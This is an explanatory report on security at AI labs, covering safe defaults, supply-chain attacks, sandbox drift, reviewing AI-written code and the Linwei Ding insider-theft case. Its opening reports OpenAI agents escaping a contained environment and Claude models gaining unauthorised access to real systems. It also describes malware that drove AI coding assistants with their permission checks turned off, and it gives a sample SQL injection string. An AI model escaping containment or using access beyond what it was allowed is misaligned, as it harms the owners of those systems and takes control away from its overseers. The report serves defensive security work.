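In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents reached outside systems from an environment meant to contain them, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*. Agents at the company did so again in September. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic says Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents because a misconfiguration in another company's test environment gave them internet access.

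Outbound rules therefore have to be as strict for the lab's own agents and test environments, including those that suppliers run, as they are for an intruder. The rules also need regular testing, because a security review before a test environment opens can catch a mistake, but someone may change a setting the following week.

Each night, Tallow runs a small program in every segment that tries to reach outside addresses that should be blocked. If any attempt succeeds, the gateway closes that segment's outside connections and the security team gets an alert. Once a month, the team tests the cap by sending 50 gigabytes of random data from the weights segment to a server that Tallow owns. This should take about 11 hours at 10 megabits per second, so the cap isn't working if the transfer finishes in seven minutes.

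## Secure-by-design and secure-by-default engineering

Tallow's nightly test finds network settings that are already wrong. The lab would have fewer of them if its engineering tools produced safe settings automatically (secure by default, as security specialists call it) and its code left less room for mistakes (secure by design).

The usual definitions come from *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with two other US agencies and partners in six countries. A product is secure by design if its makers built it "in a way that reasonably protects against malicious cyber actors" who try to get into devices, data or connected systems. The makers have to identify likely attacks before building it and include protections in the design. A product is secure by default if it is "resilient against prevalent exploitation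 techniques out of the box without additional charge". Users get this protection without doing anything, and the product should make it obvious when they give it up.

Suppose Tallow builds its own service for storing experiment results in buckets, which are named containers for files. Under secure by design, the team decides before writing any code that every read must pass through one permission check and leave a log entry. Under secure by default, a new bucket is private unless someone makes it public. A lab can have either without the other. Even with an excellent permission check, files leak if new buckets start out public and an engineer forgets to make one private. A flaw in the permission check can also leak files from private buckets, which everyone believes are safe.

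CISA and its partners were addressing companies that sell software. Inside a lab, the team that builds internal tools plays the seller's role, and the researchers are its customers. Researchers rarely read the settings page, so an unsafe default exposes them to risks they don't know about.

### The current status of the guidance

CISA released a second edition of its secure-by-design guidance in October 2023 with seventeen US and foreign agencies, according to ZwillGen's *Secure by Design* (2023). It also asked software companies to sign a voluntary pledge. About 300 had signed by April 2025, when Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, the two officials who led the work, resigned (Nextgov/FCW's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025)). CISA's then-acting director told CyberScoop that the agency's approaches would "evolve" but that its commitment to the principles had not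 changed. The agency has since had fewer people to act on that commitment, and Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) describes sweeping cuts to its staff and funding.

The initiative still exists in some form. In July 2026, a senior CISA official linked it to new advice on handling reports of security flaws (Jamison, 2026, *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*). But the agency has moved its 2023 announcement to an archive of pages that may no longer reflect its policy. Lord and Zabierek have since started their own software safety organisation (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization*). The guidance was never a regulation, so following it is voluntary. The advice is still relevant because the errors it addresses are still common.

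### Ruling out whole classes of error

Most break-ins in the two years covered by CISA's August 2026 review of software flaws came from opportunistic criminals who scanned the internet for known flaws in badly written software, according to *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (Zorz, 2026). Anthropic's ASL-2 standard is meant to stop these attackers. Of the flaws in CISA's catalogue of those that attackers have used, 41.5 percent belong to types that have appeared on a standard list of the 25 worst types nearly every year since 2019. Engineers can repeat a mistake after fixing one instance of it, but removing a whole type of flaw prevents that and also eliminates the instances nobody has found yet.

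Templates guard against wrong settings. When a Tallow engineer creates a storage bucket, a template makes it private, turns on logging and allows access only from the lab's network. Suppose engineers create 400 buckets a year. If they had to make each one private themselves and remembered 98 percent of the time, eight buckets a year would end up open to the internet without anyone knowing which. If buckets start private and 2 percent need to be public, engineers have to request those eight exceptions, so the lab has a record of each one.

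Help Net Security's *How Secure by Design helps developers build secure software* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that a feature should be left off if 80 percent of users don't need it. Templates set things only once, so if Tallow improves its template in June, the buckets created in May keep their old settings. A rule that the storage service enforces on every bucket avoids this, but somebody first has to look for programs that depend on the old behaviour.

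**Injection.** This happens when a program mistakes data for instructions. Suppose a web page at Tallow looks up experiments by owner, and builds its database query by pasting in whatever the user typed:

`SELECT * FROM runs WHERE owner = 'lee'`

If a program pastes the owner's name into a database query exactly as typed, a user who types `lee' OR 'a'='a` turns the condition into `owner = 'lee' OR 'a'='a'`. Since 'a' always equals 'a', the database returns everyone's experiments. CISA and its partners recommend parameterised queries, in which the program sends the query with a placeholder for the name and supplies the name separately. The database has already parsed the query by then, so it treats the whole input as a name and finds no matches.

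Engineers can still forget to do this. A stricter library accepts only query text that an engineer wrote out in the source code and rejects text assembled while the program is running. The pasted version then doesn't compile, so the engineer finds out within seconds and no reviewer has to spot the mistake. A lab can keep the unusual queries that this rule would block in one file that the security team reviews.

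**Memory errors.** A program written in C or C++ might set aside 64 bytes for a file's title. If the file contains a 200-byte title and the program doesn't check the length, the extra 136 bytes overwrite whatever comes next in memory. An attacker who chooses those bytes carefully can make the program run the attacker's instructions. Memory-safe languages such as Rust, Go and Java check the length automatically and stop the program instead. Rust's compiler also rejects most code that could use memory after releasing it.

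The best figures on what this achieves come from Google's Android phone software. Google (2024) reported that memory errors fell from 76 to 24 percent of Android's vulnerabilities over six years as developers moved to memory-safe languages. *Memory-Safe Code Adoption Has Made Android Safer* (Dark Reading, 2024) reports that the number of these errors also fell, from 223 in 2019 to a projected 36 for 2024, so the smaller share is not just the result of other flaws becoming more common. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that in November 2025 the share was below 20 percent for the first time.

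Google achieved this without rewriting its old code. Its developers used safe languages mainly for new code, while people found and fixed flaws in the old code. If fixes remove half of the remaining flaws every two years and nobody adds new ones, 100 flaws fall to about 6 in eight years.

Vander Stoep also compares Rust directly with C and C++. Google had found one potential memory vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, and fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical figure of around 1,000 per million for C and C++. One case is very little to base a rate on, but it is compatible with a true number of at most about five or six, which would still be only about one per million lines. A greater uncertainty is that the C and C++ figure is historical, and people have had less time to find flaws in the newer Rust code.

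Vander Stoep compares working speed more carefully, matching changes of similar size and counting only those by Android's own developers, many of whom write both languages. Rust changes needed about 20 percent fewer revisions than C++ changes and spent about 25 percent less time in review. Developers had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. He doesn't control for the code's purpose, so some of the difference could come from teams choosing Rust for easier jobs.

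AI labs would gain less than Google did from switching to memory-safe languages, because researchers mostly write Python, which is already memory-safe. But Python programs rely on C++ libraries for heavy computation, and a lab's servers have to read images and documents from strangers. The code that reads these files is a sensible place to start switching. Google has already used Rust to replace the code in its Chromium browser that reads PNG images, web fonts and JSON (a common data format).

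**Secrets in code.** An engineer who pastes a password or API key into a program gives it to everyone who can read the program. In May 2026, a researcher at GitGuardian, a company that scans public code for secrets, found keys to CISA's cloud systems in a public repository. Nine emails about it went unanswered, and CISA learned of the problem only when a reporter called, according to Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026). Replacing the keys took longer than expected because so many other systems depended on them.

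The safe default is for a program to request its credentials from a separate store when it starts, so engineers never handle them. A scanner can also reject any code change that appears to contain a key. If a key gets through anyway, the lab has to cancel it, because the repository keeps every earlier version of the code even after someone deletes the line.

**Model files that run code.** Researchers often download models from public sites, and for years most of those models came as pickle files. Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving data. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the data, and these can call almost any function on the computer, including ones that delete files or send them elsewhere. A researcher who opens a malicious model file therefore runs the attacker's program with the researcher's own access rights.

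A file in the safetensors format, which Hugging Face developed, begins with a list that gives the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, and the rest is the numbers themselves. The format has no place for instructions, so the program that reads the file only has to copy the numbers into memory. The format doesn't show whether someone has altered the numbers, so the lab still needs to compare the file's hash with one from a trusted source. Some models also come with their own Python files, which are as risky as any other downloaded program.

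PyTorch, the library that most AI researchers use, made its restricted mode for opening pickle files the default in version 2.6, released in January 2025. The mode, which blocks most functions, had long been available, but users had to turn it on. A few months after that release, PyTorch's developers disclosed a flaw that let a malicious file run code in earlier versions even with the mode on. A file format that can't hold instructions gives stronger protection than a filter designed to block dangerous ones.

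### A code change on its way to production

Safe libraries prevent accidents, but a thief with an engineer's login may want to add harmful code on purpose. Labs guard against this by controlling how code gets from an engineer's laptop to the servers that customers use. Here is how a change to Tallow's customer-facing service gets there:

1. The engineer proposes the change. The repository doesn't let anyone edit the main version directly.
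2. A second engineer reads the change and approves it. If the author edits it afterwards, the approval lapses.
3. Automated tests check that the service still works and look for known kinds of flaw and for secrets.
4. A build service turns the approved code into a program on a fresh machine that no engineer can log in to.
5. The build service signs a record of the program's origin, called provenance. It contains the program's hash, the repository and version of the code, and the build instructions.
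6. Before a production server starts the program, it checks the signature, the hash and the repository. If any of them is wrong, the program doesn't start.

The researchers in the Hacktron case got as far as step 1 at OpenAI with their harmless change, which nobody accepted. An attacker who controls an engineer's laptop can't slip altered code into the finished program, because the program is built on another machine. If they break into a production server and upload their own program, they fail at step 6 unless they can also switch off the check.

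The usual standard for steps 4 and 5 is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which began at Google and now belongs to an industry foundation. Its build levels are as follows.

| SLSA build level | What the lab has to do | What this makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Produce a provenance record for each program | Releasing the wrong version by mistake |
| 2 | Have a hosted build service create and sign the record | Altering the program after the build |
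| 3 | Isolate builds from each other, and keep the signing key away from the build's own steps | Altering the program during the build, or forging its record |

Level 1 is quick to reach but does little against an attacker, who can forge the record. A lab should use level 3 for anything that handles model weights. Provenance still doesn't show that a program is safe, because the program gets the same signature whether the reviewer who approved it was careful or careless.

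Anthropic expected the May 2025 version of its ASL-3 standard to include most of this. The policy mentions a software inventory, artifact integrity (proof that nobody has altered a file) and binary authorization (the check in step 6). These were meant to ensure that the company used "only trusted code and hardware" to develop its models. The policy doesn't specify which systems the checks must cover.

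Coverage matters because most code at a lab never reaches production. A researcher may run 50 versions of an experiment in a day and throw away 49, and nobody will review them all. Tallow lets unreviewed code run, but only in a research segment without production credentials or the weights of Tallow's best models. An experiment that needs those weights has to read them through a reviewed program, in addition to getting the usual access approvals. This is a compromise, because unreviewed code can still read valuable methods and results in the research segment.

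### Dependencies and the Nx attack

Most of the code in a modern program comes from outside the lab that builds it. A project might name 30 packages, which in turn need several hundred others, and the lab's engineers have read almost none of that code. When a package's owner publishes a new version, many tools install it automatically.

Attackers used this on 26 August 2025 against Nx, a popular tool for building JavaScript projects. Nx had an automated process that pasted the title of each proposed change into a command, so any command written in the title would also run. This is the same kind of mistake as in the database query above. The attackers used this flaw to steal the token that lets Nx's developers publish new versions, and then published malicious ones.

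When a developer installed one of these versions, a script searched the computer for passwords, access tokens and cryptocurrency wallets. It also looked for AI coding assistants from Anthropic, Google and Amazon, and used them, with their permission checks turned off, to search for sensitive files. The script then posted what it found in a public repository under the developer's account. The malicious versions were available for a little over five hours, and GitGuardian counted 2,349 stolen secrets.

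Pinning would have protected many of the victims. A project that pins its dependencies lists the exact version and hash of every package, including indirect dependencies, and the installer rejects anything else. New versions are installed only when an engineer changes the list. However, the Nx extension for code editors automatically fetched the latest version of Nx when a developer opened the editor, so even developers whose projects were pinned could get the malicious version, which is why a lab has to pin its tools as well as its projects.

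Pinning also delays security fixes, so somebody has to update the list regularly. A waiting period is a good compromise. If Tallow accepts new versions only after seven days, it avoids any attack discovered within a week, which would have included this one. The security team can waive the delay for urgent fixes. Provenance would also have helped, because the attackers published with a stolen token and not through the project's build service, so their versions couldn't have had a valid record from it. If the computers that install packages can reach only approved sites, stolen data is harder to send out, though many labs have to allow GitHub, where this script sent it.

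A software inventory, or software bill of materials, lists every package in every program that the lab runs. It helps the lab find out which machines installed Nx the day after an attack like this one, though it can't prevent the attack. An analyst can look this up in minutes if the inventory includes developers' laptops. Otherwise, somebody has to ask every team, and some teams won't know. CISA advises US agencies to go further and require a formal review before anyone adopts an open-source package, according to Jamison (2026), in *CISA Releases Open Source Software Security Guidance for Agencies*. A lab could reasonably limit such reviews to packages it hasn't used before.

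### OpenAI's repository and test environments

Five people told Reuters, in a report carried by The Indian Express, that OpenAI's main code repository lets employees see projects unrelated to their own work. They also said that some employees had raised security concerns with senior leaders and the board even before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Some came away believing that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

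How much code employees can see depends on defaults. In an open repository, every employee can see a new project unless its team moves it elsewhere, and a busy team may not think to. The size and complexity of the code used to offer some protection, because an intruder would have needed weeks to find anything useful. AI agents can now search it far more quickly, so a lab that accepted this risk in 2022 ought to reconsider it.

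OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories. This doesn't account for the rest of that work, and people outside the company can't tell how much there is. OpenAI also said it had restricted access to sensitive research documents, which the five people said it used to keep widely available on GitHub and Slack.

Three people also told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes where researchers test new models. Employees often modified these tools for their own work, and the changes were not always checked for security problems. OpenAI said it now conducts regular reviews. It also pointed to its security programme under Dane Stuckey, who became its chief information security officer in October 2024.

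A sandbox that starts out safe may become unsafe as people change it. Suppose Tallow's sandbox has no internet access, and a researcher opens one connection to download a dataset. The next team copies that version because it works, and after a year most sandboxes have a connection that nobody remembers approving. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face came from agents in a test environment of this general kind, although Reuters doesn't attribute it to an unreviewed change. Labs can prevent this by reviewing every sandbox change the way they review production code, and by rebuilding each sandbox from the approved version every night, so that a manual change lasts a day at most.

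### Code written by AI

Review by a second person depends on people writing code slowly enough for others to read it. Suppose each of Tallow's engineers produces three changes a week, and each change takes a colleague 30 minutes to review. Each engineer then spends an hour and a half a week on reviews. If AI tools raise output to 30 changes per engineer, each engineer must either spend 15 hours a week on reviews or cut each review to three minutes to stay within the original hour and a half.

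Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering work, found signs of this in *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025), a study of data from more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98 percent more changes than those that used it little, and their reviews took 91 percent longer. The teams weren't assigned at random, so other differences between them may explain part of this. The tools have also advanced since then and write more code.

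Reviewers also have reason to read AI-written code closely. The security company Veracode gave more than 100 models 80 programming tasks for its *2025 GenAI Code Security Report*, and 45 percent of the resulting code contained a known type of security flaw. Newer and larger models were better at writing code that worked, but their code was no more secure. Veracode chose tasks in which such a flaw was likely, so the rate for ordinary code should be lower. Today's models may also do better than those of mid-2025.

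Models sometimes name packages that don't exist, and an attacker can register one of those names and wait for someone to install the package. A lab that allows only packages from its own approved store avoids this problem, whether a person or a model wrote the code.

CIS and SAFECode (2026), two non-profit organisations that publish security guidance, advise companies to give AI-generated code the same testing, review and validation as human code. That is a sensible minimum, but labs still have to find enough reviewers. The most reliable way to need fewer is to depend more on automatic safeguards, such as libraries that reject unsafe queries, because they work equally well however many changes there are to check. Memory-safe languages help for the same reason, and Google's figures suggest that they also make reviews shorter.

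A lab can also sort changes by risk. At Tallow, a change to a help page's wording needs only automated tests, while a change to login, access rights or the code that reads model weights needs two human reviewers, even when reviewers are busy. Changes to the list of sensitive files also have to need two reviewers, because otherwise an agent could remove a file from the list and then change that file without their review.

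An AI model that reviews AI-written code will catch many ordinary mistakes, but it is weaker protection against deliberate ones. If the author and reviewer are the same model, or were trained on similar data, they may miss the same things, and text hidden in the code could mislead both. Adding a human reviewer helps most when the human catches what the model misses. If each misses 20 percent of flaws, 4 percent get past both when their misses are independent, but 10 percent do when the human also misses half of the flaws the model misses. AI review is therefore a useful addition to human review of sensitive code, but a poor replacement for it.

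### When people override the defaults

Researchers often object that safe defaults slow them down, and that people under pressure will turn the defaults off. The objection has some force at AI labs, where a few weeks can decide which company releases a model first. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that competition is so intense that AI leaders "can’t sacrifice velocity for security". CISA and its partners concede that their approach may raise development costs, though they expect it to save money on maintenance later.

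With a good default, researchers spend time on security settings only in the rare cases that need something unusual. Suppose Tallow's researchers start 1,000 jobs a week. If they take five minutes to choose the settings for each job, they spend 83 hours a week on it. If a template chooses the settings and 3 percent of jobs need an exception that takes 20 minutes to arrange, they spend 10 hours.

But this depends on the default suiting most people. If 30 percent of jobs need an exception, the researchers spend 100 hours, and the template has made things worse. In this example the break-even point is 25 percent (5 ÷ 20). A lab should count how often people override each default. When a third of them do, changing the default, perhaps by offering a second template for the work the first doesn't fit, is usually better than sending another reminder.

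Software vendors often publish a hardening guide, a list of settings that customers should change to make a product safe. CISA and its partners want them to replace it with a loosening guide, which starts from safe settings and explains in plain language the risk of loosening each one. Tallow puts that explanation on the screen where a researcher makes the change. Someone who wants to make a storage bucket public sees that anyone on the internet will be able to read its 12,400 files, and has to give a reason and an end date. Most people who only wanted to share one file with a colleague will stop there, especially if the same screen has a button for sharing a single file.

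## Insider risk: combining badge, login and network records

An insider's badge, laptop and login are all genuine, so each system's records look like an ordinary working day. A theft may show up only when someone compares records across systems.

### Joining the records

Here are three patterns that Tallow, the invented lab, could look for.

| Pattern | What the separate records show | What the joined records show |
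|---|---|---|
| Two places at once | A badge opens the San Francisco office at 09:12. The same person logs in with a security key at 09:40 | The login came from Beijing, about 9,500 kilometres away |
| Access outside the role | An account opens training code that it has permission to read | Its owner moved to marketing in March |
| Copying before leaving | An engineer uploads 400 files to personal storage | The engineer resigns three weeks later |

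Tallow's door system stores badge numbers, its login service stores usernames and its personnel system stores names. To join the records, Tallow uses a table that links all three to one employee number. A program then searches each employee's entries for the day for combinations that shouldn't occur.

Location is the least reliable part of these records. An internet address gives only a rough position, and a VPN, which routes traffic through another server, can make an engineer in Beijing appear to be in California. A better test is whether someone's laptop joins the office network on a day when their badge opens the office door. If it doesn't, either the laptop stayed at home or somebody else used the badge.

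Most mismatches will be innocent, as with any alert for a rare event, so the analyst should ask the employee for an explanation before accusing anyone. A second mismatch in the same week deserves more attention.

### What Linwei Ding copied

Google already combined badge and login records when one of its engineers, Linwei Ding, copied thousands of pages about its AI supercomputers. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), Google kept badge times, login addresses and two-factor records in one database, which software and analysts checked. A login from one place and a badge scan in another were supposed to trigger an alert. Google also restricted sensitive files to staff whose jobs required them.

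Ding's job did require them. He joined in May 2019 and worked on software that helps chips run AI workloads efficiently. From 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023 he uploaded confidential files to a personal Google account. The files described Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one computer. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National* (2025) also lists a custom network card. None of the charges concerned model weights.

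The number of files alleged grew from more than 500 in the first indictment to more than 1,000 in the second. By the trial, prosecutors put the total at over 1,200 documents with more than 14,000 pages and said 2,425 of those pages contained trade secrets, according to The Wire China, a business magazine.

He copied text and screenshots into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those. Matt Linton, a member of Google's security team, testified that this removed details such as the author and the original folder, which a monitoring tool called WebProtect used to flag files. A limit on upload size would not have helped much either, because if each page took 300 kilobytes, 14,000 pages would come to about 4 gigabytes, or only 12 megabytes a day over the period.

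Google discovered these uploads around 29 December 2023, 587 days after the first one. It did so because someone outside the company, whose identity isn't publicly known, reported that Ding had presented himself in Beijing as the head of a start-up.

### The badge and the missed chance

A colleague scanned Ding's badge while he was abroad. Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* (2024) gives the indictment's dates as 4, 6 and 8 December 2023. The colleague, an intern, testified that Ding hadn't told her he was raising money for a start-up. She also said that people often scanned badges for one another after Google tightened its office attendance policy that year. The policy had given staff a reason to falsify records that security relied on.

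The timeline below marks the records that could have raised an alarm at each point.

| Date | Event | Records that could have raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 | Ding uploads 129 files to a personal account | Uploads, joined with laptop records of notes becoming PDFs |
| June to July 2022 | He brings the total to nearly 600 files, and a Chinese start-up, Rongshu, offers him a job | Repeated bulk uploads to the same account |
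| 29 October 2022 to 25 March 2023 | He stays in China and meets investors for Rongshu | Login locations, joined with leave and travel reports |
| August 2023 | He uploads a product video and downloads a voice changer to his work laptop | Uploads and newly installed software |
| 24 November 2023 | He pitches his own start-up, Zhisuan, in Beijing | None inside Google, though the investor MiraclePlus published a summary the next day |
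| 2 December 2023 | He uploads more files to a second personal account | Uploads. Google noticed these |
| 4, 6 and 8 December 2023 | The intern scans his badge in California | Badge scans, joined with login locations or door cameras |
| 8 December 2023 | A Google investigator questions him by video | The badge scan that day, the address he called from, and his earlier uploads |
| 26 December 2023 | He resigns | His full upload history |
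| 28 December 2023 | He tries to open many internal documents and Google's systems refuse some | Refused requests, joined with the resignation |

An alarm could have come on the first day, but the best chance to catch Ding was 8 December, because Google was already investigating him. Investigator Bradley Fuller called him at 9 a.m. in California, which was 1 a.m. in China. Fuller testified that the room was very dark and that Ding didn't seem to be in the office. The intern scanned Ding's badge in California the same day. Nobody compared the call with the badge record, and the mismatch alert described in the indictment didn't expose him either.

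Fuller asked Ding about the files from 2 December. Ding said he wanted a record of his work and had no plans to leave, then signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential material. Fuller closed the case without knowing about the earlier uploads, which were already in Google's logs and which the company found there three weeks later. A statement like Ding's gives little assurance unless the company checks it, and searching for one person's earlier uploads takes minutes.

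Discovering the uploads on 8 December might have prevented Ding from later downloading the stolen material to his own computer, though it would not have undone the uploads. He downloaded the material less than two weeks before he resigned, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* (2026).

In Google's defence, its main logging system recorded about 3 trillion data points a day, and its upload monitor recorded 6 million events. But a rule that compares badge records with logins uses only a few entries per employee per day, so the case supports making good use of existing records more than it supports collecting new ones.

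### The verdict, the sentence and the appeal

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Economic espionage requires that the defendant intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted Ding of the espionage counts, but the theft convictions stand. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that the judge found no indication that Ding meant to give trade secrets to anyone in the Chinese government.

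At trial the defence called the files personal notes. Prosecutors presented no evidence that Ding had forwarded or opened them after uploading them, though he had told investors he could copy Google's platform. A defence expert thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system from the documents.

On 1 September, Judge Chhabria sentenced Linwei Ding to one day less than a year in prison. The sentence also included two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Prosecutors had asked for 70 months, according to a Vietnamese report, Soha's *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge considered too low for the seriousness of the theft (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*).

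Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

### Access and screening

Combining badge, login and network records works best when few people have access to each secret. John Carlin, a former Justice Department official, told Axios (*Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle*, 2024) that AI developers should start with an inventory of their proprietary data and who has access to it. At Tallow, each role has a list of the systems it needs. When someone changes jobs, their old permissions end automatically and their new manager requests any that the new role lacks. Every three months, the owner of each sensitive data store confirms the names on its access list.

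Role-based access would not have kept Ding from most of what he took, because his job covered it. It can still limit what one person can reach. A chip engineer may need the specifications of one chip this month but not those of every version, so granting access by project, with an end date, protects more than granting it by job title.

Pre-hire screening mostly checks applicants' identities and work histories. It can catch impostors, such as the North Korean workers whom Mandiant found using false identities. It would probably have cleared Ding, who had worked at two established chip companies. In August 2020, more than a year after joining Google, he first talked to the recruiter who later introduced him to Rongshu. He made his first upload two years after that conversation.

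Aviv Nahum, who runs the insider-risk start-up Above Security, told The Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by Mint, that checking someone's identity and then trusting them misses threats that develop over time. His company sells an alternative, but the dates in Ding's case support his claim. A lab can repeat checks for the few roles with the most access and ask staff each year to declare outside jobs, companies and investments. A dishonest employee will lie on the form, but the declaration gives honest staff a reason to ask early about a side project, and a false declaration gives the lab something definite to investigate.

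### Removing access on departure

A lab can test its departure procedure against Ding's last days at Google. The tip arrived at night, and Google suspended his network access within an hour. The next morning he entered the campus on a guest badge, which suggests that whoever issued it didn't know about the suspension. His laptop still worked, and he deleted thousands of PDFs, emptied the trash and removed the voice changer before Google locked it about an hour after he arrived. Google collected the laptop on 4 January, three days before his one-way flight to Beijing.

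At Tallow, a departure goes as follows:

1. The manager records the resignation the same day, which alerts the security team.
2. An analyst reviews the leaver's uploads and unusual file access for as far back as the logs go. Ding's main uploads ended 238 days before he resigned, so a 90-day review would have missed them.
3. The manager cuts the leaver's access to what the handover requires.
4. At the end, one command disables the account, ends open sessions, locks the laptop and cancels the badge. It also puts the person's name on reception's list. If the lab suspects theft, it does this first and reviews the files afterwards.
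5. The leaver returns devices and keys, and the team changes any shared passwords and finds new owners for the leaver's service accounts.

If 120 people leave in a year and each review takes an hour, the reviews take three working weeks in total. That is little time for an industry where people change employers so often. OpenAI and Apple are in court over claims that poached employees took confidential files to their new jobs, and xAI has sued an engineer who left for OpenAI.

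No procedure can make departing employees forget what they know. When Rongshu's chairman asked whether there were confidentiality requirements about Google's internal library, Ding replied that once someone had left the job, the requirements covered the documents but not the knowledge. He was partly right. Former employees may generally use their skills and experience, but a trade secret remains one even if somebody has memorised it. Exit interviewers should explain the difference with examples from the person's own work.

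### Training and reporting

AI companies put considerable effort into security training. OpenAI tells staff about a stranger at a playground who regularly brings a child along, makes small talk about work and turns out to be a spy. It also advises them not to wear its logo outside the office and warns that spies may offer sex or romance. Anthropic and Google give similar warnings. But there is little reason to expect training to stop someone who has decided to steal. Google trained all its employees to protect confidential information, and Ding had signed an agreement to do so.

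The best evidence on whether training changes behaviour concerns phishing. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial in which more than 19,500 employees of a San Diego hospital system received ten simulated phishing emails over eight months. Staff who got training after falling for an email failed later tests only 1.7 percentage points less often than staff who got none. In a company of 1,000 people, that is about 17 fewer failures per email, and an attacker may need only one person to fail. Recently completing the annual security course made no significant difference.

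The trial measured mistakes, and a similar trial of deliberate theft would be hard to run because so few employees steal. Still, its results are a reason to expect small effects from general training courses and to spend more on controls that don't depend on people paying attention. Training is more promising when it covers one specific act. "Never scan a colleague's badge" is easy to remember, and a screen showing the badge owner's photograph lets a guard enforce the rule even when employees forget it.

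People also need somewhere to report what they notice. The intern could have told someone about the badge, and a stranger's report exposed Ding when Google's monitoring had not. A lab should therefore publish an address for tips from both staff and outsiders, and have someone read it at weekends too. Colleagues will report more if a report usually leads to a quiet question to the person concerned. Employees also need a way to report that a foreign government is pressuring them through relatives, with a promise that they will be helped instead of dismissed.

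### The dispute over nationality

Some Trump administration officials regard AI companies' employment of Chinese nationals as a national security vulnerability and allege that some of these employees share secrets with Beijing. Their best argument is that an authoritarian government can pressure employees by threatening their families, so even a loyal person may become a risk.

Critics point to the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme from Trump's first term. Most of its prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin failed, rights groups criticised it, and the Biden administration ended it in 2022. Excluding Chinese researchers would also deprive labs of much of the world's top AI talent. At Ding's trial, prosecutors told the jury that starting a business in China is not a crime, and the judge later rejected a claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent,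 according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

Suppose a lab has 2,000 employees, 500 of them from a country that worries officials. If 3 in 1,000 of those 500 would steal, compared with 1 in 1,000 of the rest, the lab should expect 1.5 thieves in each group. Dismissing all 500 would remove half of the expected thieves, along with more than 498 honest people. The lab would still need every other control for the remaining half, and its other foreign staff would have learned not to report approaches from their governments.

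Foreign governments also recruit citizens of other countries. Ahmad Abouammo, an American, received a 42-month sentence for spying for Saudi Arabia while he worked at Twitter.

US law generally forbids employers from discriminating by national origin, although export rules can require a licence before some foreign employees see controlled technology. Where those rules don't apply, it makes more sense to base screening and monitoring on what a role can access than on where someone was born, so that everyone who can read model weights gets the same checks.

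### Monitoring and trust

Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence intelligence official, called Google's handling of its insider threat "horrific". Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a think tank, was more forgiving of companies in general, telling Axios in 2024 that insider theft is hard to catch without a camera always watching employees and that "there really is no perfect solution".

Combining records makes them more intrusive. A badge log shows when an engineer arrived, but combined with calendars, messages and login locations it can reveal a job interview, an illness or a relationship. Researchers who feel watched may also stop asking colleagues about work outside their own project, and those conversations often lead to useful ideas.

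A lab can limit this by running its rules on employee numbers and revealing a name only when a rule triggers. It can also tell staff which combinations of records it looks for. A thief may adapt, but an attendance trick like Ding's is harder to arrange when colleagues know that badge records are checked against laptop logins. Managers should not have access to the joined records to judge performance, since staff will otherwise keep falsifying them, as they did at Google.

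### Leak control and the OpenAI dismissals

The same records can identify an employee who contacts a regulator or an outside safety group. OpenAI dismissed two researchers over alleged leaks in 2024, and Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that it wasn't clear what they were accused of leaking. A larger dispute followed when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company confirmed three dismissals on 1 October 2026, the day after staff found a listening device in a conference room, but the dismissals and the device appear to be unrelated.

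OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Geo News, *OpenAI firings*, 2026). On 9 October it added that its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers described in an open letter. OpenAI denied that the decision was related to raising safety concerns, according to its full statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

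The researchers give a different account in Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said the company cited how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three also fear that the dismissals have discouraged others from speaking openly.

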